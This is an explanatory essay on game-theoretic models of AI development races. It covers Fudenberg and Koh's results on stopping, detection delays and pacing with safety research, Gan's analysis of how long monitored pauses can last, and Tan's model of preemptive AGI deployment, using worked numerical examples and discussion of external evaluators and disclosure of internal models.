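A firm could stop advancing months before its rivals notice. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that news of a stop arrives at a rate ω, after a random delay that averages 1/ω. A firm then learns that its rival has stopped, but not when. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still advancing or has recently stopped.

The firm that stops first now keeps losing customers to its rival until the rival learns that it has stopped, and the advancing frontier keeps adding to the risk of catastrophe in the meantime. If detection is too slow, stopping first is never worthwhile and racing forever becomes an equilibrium.

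To calculate how slow is too slow, Fudenberg and Koh use profits of the form e^(αt_i − βt_j) and a constant hazard λ that is greater than α. Under perfect observation both firms would stop at once. With delayed news, racing forever is an equilibrium if

ω ≤ rα / (λ − α + β),

where r is the discount rate. In their numerical example, r is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and λ is 1 a year. (These numbers break a condition stated in the paper, that r exceed α − β, but the values below are finite anyway because the hazard is so high.) The threshold is then 1/15, so an average delay of up to 15 years is short enough to rule out racing forever.

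That delay is surprisingly long. With a hazard of 1 a year and news that takes 15 years on average, the chance that the rival hears of the stop before the catastrophe is only 1 in 16. That is still enough to make stopping first worthwhile, because both firms stopping is worth so much more than racing. If current profit is 1 a year, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.2, and stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.7. A firm that stops first therefore gives up less than half a unit of value for a chance to gain almost nine.

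Less patient firms need faster detection. At a discount rate of 30 percent, the longest acceptable delay falls from 15 years to five. A lower hazard also makes cooperation harder. With a hazard of 0.6 and the original discount rate, the longest acceptable delay is seven years. When detection is too slow, racing forever is the worst equilibrium, but the firms can still stop in others, for instance if each expects the other to stop at the same time.

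Fast detection rules out racing forever, but each firm still prefers to stop second. Suppose that, in the same example, news that a firm has stopped takes a month on average to reach its rival. Stopping first is worth about 9.1. If the rival has just stopped, racing until the news arrives is worth 9.6. The firms are in a war of attrition, a contest in which each waits for the other to give way. But a month of racing by both lowers the value to each firm by about 0.6, which is more than the advantage of about 0.5 from stopping second, so a long wait isn't worthwhile.

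As detection gets faster, the advantage of stopping second shrinks in proportion to the delay, while the loss from racing together for a given time stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh show that the frontier therefore passes the upper bound by an average of order 1/ω. When detection is fast, halving the delay roughly halves their limit on the overshoot.

The guaranteed limit on the overshoot is fairly loose. With the numbers above, if news takes a day on average to arrive, the average overshoot is at most 15 days. If it takes a week, the limit is five months, which at this hazard carries a 34 percent chance of catastrophe. For delays longer than about 20 days, the formula gives no limit, although both firms still stop eventually. These are worst cases over all equilibria, so the firms may well stop much sooner.

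### When the rival may never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational and that the rival knows the same about it. Fudenberg and Koh now add a chance that the rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. Such a rival could be a developer that dismisses the danger, or one whose leaders want the technology whatever the consequences. From the outside, it looks the same as a rational developer that hasn't stopped yet.

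This example uses the same numbers, with an average detection delay of two years, and assumes that a rational rival would stop now. If the rival is rational, a firm gets 10 by also stopping now, but 5.5 by racing until it confirms that the rival has stopped, because the hazard continues in the meantime. If the rival never stops, waiting is better, because racing on is worth 1.2 and stopping is worth 0.7. Stopping together is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival is rational is at least 8.7 percent.

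Stopping first requires more trust if a rational rival would race until it saw a stop. Such a rival would follow only after the news arrived, so stopping first against it is worth 3.2, which is 2.1 more than racing forever. The potential loss against a rival that never stops is still about 0.4. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the rival is rational is at least 17.4 percent.

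These two thresholds divide trust into three ranges. Below 8.7 percent, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, even if both are rational. Between 8.7 and 17.4 percent, they may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17.4 percent, racing forever with certainty is no longer an equilibrium for two rational firms.

Some risk of catastrophe may remain in the highest zone, because each firm may gamble that the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh put an upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever. The limit is the square of the ratio between the odds that a rival is rational at the upper threshold and the actual odds. It is 24 percent when the chance of a rational rival is 30 percent, and 4 percent when that chance is 50 percent. If one firm is crazy, it keeps racing whatever its rival does, so trust can't prevent the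 catastrophe.

The thresholds are low because the example assumes an extreme hazard. A hazard of 1 a year means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a year, so even a small chance of stopping is valuable. When the hazard is lower, firms need more trust in each other. At 0.6 a year, each firm would need to think its rival at least 38 percent likely to be rational, or in every equilibrium the firms would race until catastrophe.

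### Why faster detection can do harm

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes it cheaper to keep racing until one has confirmation that the rival has stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops and there is nothing to confirm. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the minimum chance that the rival is rational therefore moves in opposite directions for the two ways of stopping:

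| Average delay before a stop is seen | Minimum chance for stopping together | Minimum chance for stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 3 months | 28.6% | 6.3% |

Suppose two firms each think the other is 8.3 percent likely to be rational. With a three-year monitoring delay, they can stop together at once. If better monitoring cuts the delay to a year, this is no longer an equilibrium, because each would rather wait to see whether the other stops. Trust is still too low for either to stop first, so every equilibrium is a race to ruin. If the delay falls to three months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and one firm can lead the other to stop. The dangerous delays are those between about seven months and about 2.3 years.

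This is a weak argument against monitoring. In the example, faster detection does this harm only if the chance that the rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, as detection gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile while stopping together still is. The slow-detection equilibrium is also fragile, because both firms must choose the same moment to stop without knowing whether the other has stopped. Still, a modest improvement in monitoring may achieve nothing when trust is very low. If the chance is below about 5 percent, even instant detection would not persuade either firm to stop.

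### How much depends on the assumptions

The firms in the model start together and advance at the same speed. A firm with a lead can't preserve it by stopping. Suppose the leader in the logit example is half a unit ahead and has 62 percent of the prize. The leader would stop at 3.8 if its rival stood still. But the rival could then climb to 3.8 without adding any risk, because the risk depends only on the frontier, and would go on to 4.1. The proof above doesn't cover this case, since it relies on the other firm not being behind.

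Real rivals may also overtake each other by luck. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models this with two competitors whose knowledge grows at random. Each can also use a less capable version of the technology that it understands better, which lowers its chance of winning but also the risk of a disaster that harms both competitors. A developer can therefore be careful without leaving the race, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can only continue or stop.

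The assumption that firms know the hazard does not require them to know where the danger threshold lies. They can even be unsure which hazard curve is correct, provided they share the same beliefs and learn only from their own survival. But uncertainty about the curve can lengthen the race. Suppose the hazard in the logit example is equally likely to be 0.05t or 0.1t. The average, 0.075t, would put the upper bound at 6.7. But the safer curve becomes more likely the longer the firms survive, which raises the upper bound to 8.9. The chance of catastrophe by that level is 92 percent.

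Disagreement about the hazard is a more serious problem. If the true hazard is 0.1t but one firm believes it is 0.05t, that firm will continue to 5.9 after a better-informed rival stops at 5, raising the total chance of catastrophe from 71 to 82 percent. A rival that expects this can no longer be sure of ending the danger by stopping at 5. If both firms make the same mistake, the upper bound moves to 10, where the true chance of catastrophe is over 99 percent.

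Fudenberg and Koh also assume that two firms at the frontier are no more dangerous than one, but in an extension they let the hazard rise with the number of firms still running. The upper bound then depends on the hazard one firm creates alone, because the last firm running faces only that hazard. If two firms in the logit example create a hazard of 0.2t and one creates 0.1t, the bound is still 5, but the chance of catastrophe on the way there rises from 71 to 92 percent. They suspect that when one firm stops, it could even encourage its rival to continue, because continuing becomes safer.

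The proof depends most on stopping being permanent. The last firm running at level 5 stops because its rival can never overtake it later. If companies can resume, as real ones usually can, a firm can rely much less on a rival's stop, however quickly it notices. Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to resume could then sustain a race beyond the upper bound, or could lead both firms to stop well below it.

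The model also leaves out progress in safety. The hazard at a given level of capability never falls, so waiting doesn't make a firm's next step safer, and the firm has no reason to pause and continue later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumptions that the hazard never falls and that stopping is permanent. In that setting, stopping forever would waste capability that later becomes safe to use.

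## Can rivals slow to the pace of safety research without an agreement?

Firms that can pause and resume can wait for safety research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether profit alone can keep two such firms at the pace of safety research without enforcement. The firms' speeds range from 0 (paused) to 1 (the maximum).

The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which lies between 0 and 1. Only a frontier above the threshold creates a hazard, which stays the same or rises with the distance. Firm i's profit is

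exp(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. When a firm races, its own profit grows at a rate of α and its rival's shrinks at a rate of β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the discount rate r exceeds α − β, which keeps the value of future profits finite.

### Two cutoffs for the hazard

The hazard can change during a race, which makes racing hard to compare with pacing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use the effective hazard, λ_eff, which is the constant hazard rate that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as the actual, changing hazard does. It is a weighted average of the hazards the firms face during the race, with more weight on early dates, when profits count for more.

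Suppose both firms are level and exactly on the safety threshold. If both race forever, each firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β, and the race is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ_eff)

per unit of current profit. If both pace forever, profit grows only at g(α − β), but there is no hazard, so pacing is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth more if λ_eff exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth the firms give up by going slower.

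Below this lower cutoff, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium. A firm that races forever is never behind, so it sets the frontier and faces the same hazard as if both firms raced. If its rival is slower, it earns more. Each firm can therefore secure at least the value of a joint race, whatever its rival does, and below the cutoff that value is higher than the value of pacing.

If a firm is slightly ahead, on the threshold, and expects its rival to race whatever happens, it can avoid the hazard for as long as it slows to the pace of safety. While it does so, it gives up growth at a rate of (1 − g)α. The rival advances equally fast in either case, so β drops out of the comparison. The leader therefore prefers to slow down if λ_eff exceeds (1 − g)α, which is the upper cutoff.

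The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rival. When both slow down, each loses some of its own growth but also suffers less from the other's. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

| Effective hazard | Is racing everywhere an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | yes | no |
| Between the cutoffs | yes | yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | no | yes |

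These are all Markov perfect equilibria. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait for it. Once firms are level, they advance with the threshold if they are on it. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up.

### A case in which both outcomes are possible

In the paper's main numerical case, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is zero at the threshold and rises by about 6.41 for each unit of distance above it. This makes the effective hazard 0.9, between the cutoffs.

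The paper leaves the unit of time open. If the unit is ten years, the discount rate is 30 percent a year, and racing raises a firm's own profit at 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 percent. The effective hazard is then 9 percent a year. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates about AI companies.

In the example, the leader starts on the threshold, 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If it paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do then:

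| What happens | Value per unit of the firm's current profit |
|---|---|
| Firms start level and both pace forever | 0.400 |
| Leader paces until its rival is level, then both pace | 0.370 |
| Both race forever | 0.345 |
| Leader paces until its rival is level, then both race | 0.340 |

If a rival always races, the leader does slightly worse by slowing down (0.3396) than by racing (0.3448). Slowing down gives the leader a short safe period, but it loses its lead permanently and the race follows anyway. If the rival will slow to the pace of safety research once it catches up, slowing down gives the leader 0.370, which is clearly better than racing.

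The potential loss is small compared with the potential gain. With the same numbers, the leader should slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 17 percent likely to pace after catching up. Firms in the middle region need some confidence in each other but don't need anyone to punish cheats. A public announcement might be enough if each firm believed it.

Firms may still have surprisingly little reason to prefer pacing to racing. If they all race from the threshold, there is an 80 percent chance of catastrophe within one unit of time, whereas pacing carries no such risk. Yet racing is worth only 14 percent less to a firm than pacing, because at this discount rate most of the value to the firm comes from profits that arrive before the danger becomes large.

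### When the leader does not wait

Pacing is harder to start between unequal firms. In the numerical case, a leader on the threshold with a lead of more than about 0.29 units would rather race forever than pace until its rival catches up. At a lead of 0.29 units, it earns 2.4 times as much as its rival. The leader in the paper's example earns only 1.35 times as much, so it would lose little by waiting.

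This also gives the follower a reason to race, because a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to wait. In this model, the leader slows down partly because its competitor will soon catch up, so a fast-growing competitor does not necessarily prevent the leader from slowing to the pace of safety research.

Pacing also requires the frontier to be close enough to the safety threshold. In the numerical case, firms that are level with each other but more than about 0.64 units above the threshold race forever, even in the pacing equilibrium. If they paused, the chance of catastrophe before safety caught up would be about 93 percent, and they would give up all growth in the meantime. Firms that wait too long can therefore lose the incentive to pace, even when the hazard is high.

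A leader that eventually waits for its rival may race first. Fudenberg and Koh show this for a leader that starts above the threshold when safety progresses at nine-tenths of the top speed. The effective hazard is 0.2018, just above the upper cutoff of 0.2, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. The leader races for a time, then pauses while its rival catches up. Racing lets it earn more before it gives up its lead. But the hazard rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety research, until more progress is no longer worth the risk.

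With a constant hazard above the threshold, a leader either pauses immediately or races forever, because postponing the pause would not change the danger it is meant to avoid. Under a rising hazard, racing now does not show that a company would refuse to slow down later.

### Faster safety research and more patient firms

If safety progresses faster, pacing requires giving up less growth, and both cutoffs fall. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers unchanged, both outcomes are possible at g = 0.5. At g = 0.6, the upper cutoff falls to 0.8, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. At g = 0.05, the lower cutoff rises to 0.95, so the firms cannot sustain pacing.

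When the hazard rises with a firm's distance from the threshold, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because it keeps a racing firm closer to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect is never larger than the first, so faster safety research never makes pacing harder to sustain in their model.

Fast safety research does not always rule out racing, however. With the same profits and discount rate, suppose the hazard rises by 3 for each unit of distance. Pacing and racing are then both possible outcomes at g = 1/2, and remain so however close g comes to 1. When safety research is nearly as fast as development, developers give up almost nothing by pacing, but racing is also almost safe because the frontier moves away from the threshold very slowly.

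More patient developers have more reason to pace, because the most dangerous part of a race comes late. In the main case, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to 1.12. That is above the upper cutoff, so a leader would slow down even if it expected its rival to keep racing. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs, because the early and late parts of a race are equally dangerous.

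### Can the threat of a permanent race do more?

Firms might achieve more if they could respond to past conduct, for example with a grim trigger, which threatens a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Under that condition, a firm that falls one unit of capability behind where racing would have taken it loses α in log profit and avoids a cumulative hazard of at most α.

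In the model with exponential profits, this threat sustains permanent pacing under the same condition as before, which is that pacing must be worth at least as much as racing. It cannot sustain pacing below the lower cutoff, because developers would then be better off under the punishment than they are when pacing.

The grim trigger extends the result to other kinds of profit, as long as each firm always gains enough from its own progress and never gains from its rival's. But pacing must then beat racing at every level of capability the firms will pass. A single later level at which profits would grow much faster can be enough to rule out permanent pacing, even if pacing beats racing today.

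Firms that remember the past can also take turns racing, with one waiting while the other races. This is an equilibrium if the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and r + λ is less than α. Each firm's profit then grows fast enough during its own turn to outweigh both discounting and the risk. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they expose themselves and everyone else to a catastrophe that pacing would avoid.

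The condition is hard to meet and fails in the main case, where r alone exceeds α. Still, it shows that cooperation between developers does not necessarily make them safer, because they may cooperate to make their gamble more profitable.

History-dependent strategies might also worsen the race, but Fudenberg and Koh derive a limit on how bad the outcome can be if r exceeds α, g exceeds 1/2, and both firms start at the threshold. A firm can pause and leave its rival to set the frontier. The rival would lose its own profits in a catastrophe, so its self-interest partly protects the firm that paused. Repeating this argument gives a minimum value that each firm must receive in every equilibrium, which rules out paths on which catastrophe is too likely too early.

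The limit applies to the chance of catastrophe by any given date and does not guarantee that the firms will ever reach safety. At the other extreme, if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms are impatient enough, firms that start level on the threshold race forever in every equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, this result requires a discount rate above 4.5, so it does not apply to the main case, where the discount rate is 3.

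### What changes when development is hidden

In the setup so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. But AI companies usually develop a model internally before they release it, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay with a fixed lag L. Until the lag has passed, a new model earns nothing, creates no hazard and is invisible to the rival.

A firm that secretly starts racing gains 1 − g units on its pacing rival for each unit of time. By the time the rival sees the first model built while racing, the cheat leads by L(1 − g). The rival can then race too, but it cannot exceed the maximum speed, so the lead is permanent.

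With a constant hazard λ, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/(r − α + β + λ), where k = r − α + βg + λ.

The first term covers the time when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. The value rises with L. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at every lag. At or above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag, because the cheat would find the race too dangerous even if its rival never responded. Between the cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a critical value. With the numbers used above, the critical lag depends heavily on the hazard:

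| Constant hazard | Critical lag | Critical lag if the time unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 5 months |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 11 months |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 2.7 years |
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 6.1 years |

A few months of secrecy therefore matter more when the case for pacing is weak. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms could keep their models secret for years without making cheating worthwhile. At 0.55, pacing is only slightly better than racing, and half a year of secrecy is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

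Shorter lags make pacing possible but do not ensure it. Joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no firm can gain by changing its strategy alone from the start. A firm level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival will keep advancing the frontier.

The lag could grow as AI becomes more useful for research. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant thought companies would sell cheaper models trained from their best ones, partly because releasing the best ones would let others copy them. Rivals would then see only a weaker version of what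 a company had.

Current rules do little to shorten the lag. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they require little disclosure of internal development and use, and most duties begin when a company releases a system to outsiders.

### What an outside evaluator would have to reveal

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. They suggest an evaluator inside the company, such as METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems. Such an evaluator would shorten the lag, so a company that wanted to slow to the pace of safety research could show its rivals that it was doing so. AI companies have since promised evaluators of this kind.

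For this to work, the news must reach the rivals, or someone who can act for them, while they still have time to respond. Rivals would learn nothing from a confidential report to the company's own board. The evaluator must also see models before release, and METR's 2026 review of Anthropic suggests how much difference this makes. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to results from unreleased models and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, on the company's own index. An earlier Anthropic document, which did not include the newest models, had put the figure at 1.7. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could still conclude that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump.

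The same review shows what companies may want to keep secret. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said the review was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised.

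McCandlish's concern does not defeat the proposal. In the model, a rival needs to know how capable a company's internal systems are, not how the company built them, so an evaluator could report the systems' capabilities without revealing the company's methods. But readers would then have to trust the evaluator's judgment, because they could not check it against the evidence.

Disclosure also matters because systems may be dangerous before release, whereas in the lag model they are harmless until then. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that major unannounced internal deployments could account for a disproportionate share of a developer's risk. If so, a developer that races in secret endangers itself earlier, which makes cheating less attractive, but it also endangers everyone else before they know that the race has begun.

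### Why verification gets harder during a pause

If rivals cannot see each other's progress, they can agree to pay for monitoring. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long such an agreement could last between two countries that pause frontier development. Unlike the firms above, these countries accumulate computing power during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes late can advance faster than one that resumes at the start.

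In his example, the follower is six months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of these left to learn from as the gap closes. But computing power doubles every six months, so after a two-year pause that both observe, the follower could close the same capability gap in 5.7 months with a secret programme. The leader would then have less than half the time to notice and respond.

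In the game, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, before the cost of monitoring, and 1 from a race. A country that advances while its rival keeps waiting gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. If monitors discover the advance in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get 1, as in a race.

Monitors discover a secret advance at a rate of m a month, so the chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Honesty is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 32 percent, so m must be at least 0.383/w. A country will accept monitoring only if it still does better than in a race. Its gain from cooperation is 1.5, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27m, so m can be at most about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

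| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries a month needed | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement lasts until month 18.9. After that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Cooperation would last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, and could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much.

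The minimum level of monitoring deters cheating only by making it unprofitable on average. A country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of not being discovered in time. Such monitoring may not reassure a government that regards a rival's success as intolerable.

When rivals are more similar, there is less time to discover a secret advance. A follower that has the leader's computing power but remains six months behind, and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A small gap made the leader more willing to wait in the result for firms above, but those firms could see each other's advances immediately.

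Gan assumes that when the countries are equal, a secret advance succeeds only if it opens a decisive lead. Cooperation can last 12.4 months if such a lead requires as much progress as the first 12 months of full-speed development, but it cannot begin if the lead requires only six months' worth.

These dates depend heavily on how fast computing power grows. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that it doubles every six months, citing Anthropic, whose quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure quadrupled in a year, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion. The paper calls this a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing companies and spending is not the same as physical computing power. If computing power instead doubled once a year, cooperation would last until about month 22 rather than month 12.4, according to Gan's formula for equal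 countries with a 12-month decisive lead.

An agreement that requires both countries to do the same safety research can prolong cooperation by making it safer and hence more valuable. In the example, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. A slower response would shorten cooperation, which would end at month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its programme.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. With the risks from his simulation, a race started at the beginning of the pause has an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a rival's secret advance by racing, so its threat to race is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk is low enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation ends at month 10.4. A higher risk of catastrophe can therefore undermine an agreement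 that depends on the threat of a race.

The two models treat a lone cheat differently, which explains why this seems to contradict the result that a high hazard makes pacing easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that races alone creates the same hazard as two firms racing, so it fears its own progress. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, one country advancing alone carries a 20 percent risk, against 40 percent when both advance. A country can then hope to win at half the risk, provided the other is too frightened to respond.

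Growing computing power would also weaken restraint without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the top speed of development permanently doubles from 1 to 2 while safety still progresses at 0.5, the lower cutoff for the hazard rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The hazard above the threshold, a constant 0.9 in this example, is then below the cutoff, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Safety research would have to speed up with development to prevent this.

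### How much depends on the assumptions

The frontier has more than two firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, uses three companies in its baseline. More firms do not necessarily make joint pacing less attractive. If a firm has two rivals and each lowers its profit at a rate of 0.75, a joint race brings each firm less growth, and the lower cutoff in the main case falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the upper cutoff stays at 1. Trust is the harder problem, because pacing holds only if every rival paces. If each rival is independently 90 percent likely to pace, a firm's confidence that pacing will hold falls from 90 percent with one rival to 66 percent with four.

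The model also assumes that a firm behind the frontier adds no danger. In Gan's simulation, where the follower has its own hazard and weaker safety research, a leader that slows down alone can increase the total risk. Without a follower, a monthly limit on the leader's hazard lowers the risk from its own systems from 75 to 65 percent, but with a racing follower, the same limit raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent. The limit slows the leader late in development, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems alongside it. This result depends on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country completes development, which makes a delay at that stage especially harmful.

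In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progress takes no effort, and the threshold rises at the same speed, g, whether the firms race, pace or pause. But if safety research competes for computing power or depends on access to more capable models, the firms' choices affect g. A firm that pays for safety research also raises the threshold for its rival, which gives each firm a reason to leave the work to the other.

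No one knows how fast safety research will progress, either. In the scenario in Gan's earlier paper on risk ceilings, the hazard of the final model without any safety knowledge is about 57 times the permitted level, so research must halve it 5.8 times. At the learning rate in *Agreements Have a Clock*, with 5 percent of computing power going to safety, that would take almost four years. If the research were half as productive, it would take almost eight.

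Pacing also requires the firms to know where the safety threshold is. If both overestimate it by 0.1 units in the main case and pace to that estimate, they face a permanent hazard of 0.64, or a 47 percent chance of catastrophe within one unit of time, while believing they are safe. If only one overestimates it, the other may mistake that honest error for cheating, which would start a permanent race under a grim trigger.

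Disagreement about the hazard lengthened the race between firms that stop for good, and it can also prevent pacing altogether. A firm that thinks the constant hazard is 0.4 will always race, because 0.4 is below the lower cutoff of 0.5. A better-informed rival that puts the hazard at 0.9 would have been willing to pace, but its best response to a firm that always races is to race too, so pacing depends on the more optimistic firm.

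Finally, the firms in the model care only about their own profits. Near the cutoff, even a small concern for losses to society can make them prefer pacing to racing. At a constant hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 and pacing 0.400. The two would be worth the same if each firm treated a catastrophe as costing it an extra tenth of a time unit's profit, at the rate it was earning when the catastrophe occurred. If a time unit is ten years, that is one year's profit, which is tiny compared with what everyone else would lose.

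## Why can a shared catastrophe deter less than a private loss?

A danger gives a developer no reason to hold back if its restraint would not reduce that danger. A catastrophe that strikes everyone can therefore deter a developer less than a much smaller loss that falls on that developer alone.

Suppose two developers each decide once whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each earns 100. A developer that races alone takes 12 from its rival, so the racer earns 112 and the rival 88. If both race, neither gains on the other, and each earns 100 again. But any racing, by one or by both, brings a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. On average, a developer earns:

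| | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 100 | 70.4 |
| It races | 89.6 | 80 |

Holding back is better for a developer if its rival also holds back, but if the rival races, racing is better whatever the size of the shared risk. At a risk of 99 percent, racing against a racing rival is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0.88. The developer faces the same danger either way, and racing lets it keep its customers.

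The shared risk still matters when the rival might hold back. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 48 percent likely to do the same. At a 50 percent risk, that threshold falls to 12 percent. Below a 10.7 percent risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

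Suppose whoever causes the catastrophe also faces a penalty, which two racing developers split equally. A developer racing against a racing rival then expects to lose a tenth of the penalty, because it has a 20 percent chance of bearing half. Without the penalty, racing was worth 9.6 more than holding back, so a penalty above 96 makes holding back better in every case. An extra loss of 1,000 for both developers would not have this effect, because against a racing rival it would lower the value of racing and the value of holding back by the same 200.

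A shared risk deters a developer only to the extent that its own restraint changes the probability of catastrophe. Suppose one racer creates a risk of 20 percent and two create 36 percent. If a rival is already racing, joining is worth 64 and staying out is worth 70.4, so holding back is better. The two choices are worth the same at a joint risk of 29.6 percent. An experiment in which only the careless player suffers a setback tests private loss, so its results may not carry over to a shared catastrophe.

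### A race to deploy first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, applies this reasoning to two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan defines as AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. A working AGI is worth V, and deploying it costs I. With probability π it is safe. Otherwise each state loses D. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other gets a share S of the value. The leader's expected payoff is

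(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs and cancels out, which leaves

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, and the follower gets nothing. A state then deploys once V passes 12.5, whatever the size of D. The other thresholds do depend on D:

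| What the threshold means | If D is 100 | If D is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The leader gains compared with no deployment at all | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| The two states together gain | 62.5 | 112.5 |

If D is 100 and V is 25, the leader expects to lose 10 but deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose 20 as the follower. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range without making either state wait longer.

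The threshold for V is higher for the two states together than for the leader alone, because the leader counts only its own loss. The gap would be much larger for two companies, since most of the people a catastrophe would harm own no part of either. If a hundred parties, including the two racers, each stood to lose 100, the joint threshold would be about 2,500 instead of 62.5.

The size of the loss, D, cancels out, but the probability of success, π, still matters. If both states lower their estimate of π from 80 to 40 percent, the deployment threshold doubles to 25 because the prize has become less likely. Tan expects that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself, since it would mainly raise estimates of D. This may underestimate how much a disaster would slow the race if it made developers doubt that their systems worked.

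The size of the loss matters again if a state thinks the two systems differ in safety. Suppose it thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 percent. If D is 100, its threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D is 200, the threshold falls to zero, so the state would deploy however little its system was worth. Fear of catastrophe speeds up the race here because the state believes that winning will make everyone safer. If both sides believe their own system is safer, at least one of them is wrong. A state that thinks its rival's system is safer, at 85 percent, deploys only if V is at least 18.75 when D is 100, or 25 when D is 200.

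### If the rival responds to restraint

The expected loss cancels out because Tan compares leading with following, so if one developer waits, its rival deploys. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. Waiting then avoids the loss, so the cancellation fails. With the numbers above, the threshold for a first strike would be 37.5, and it would rise with D.

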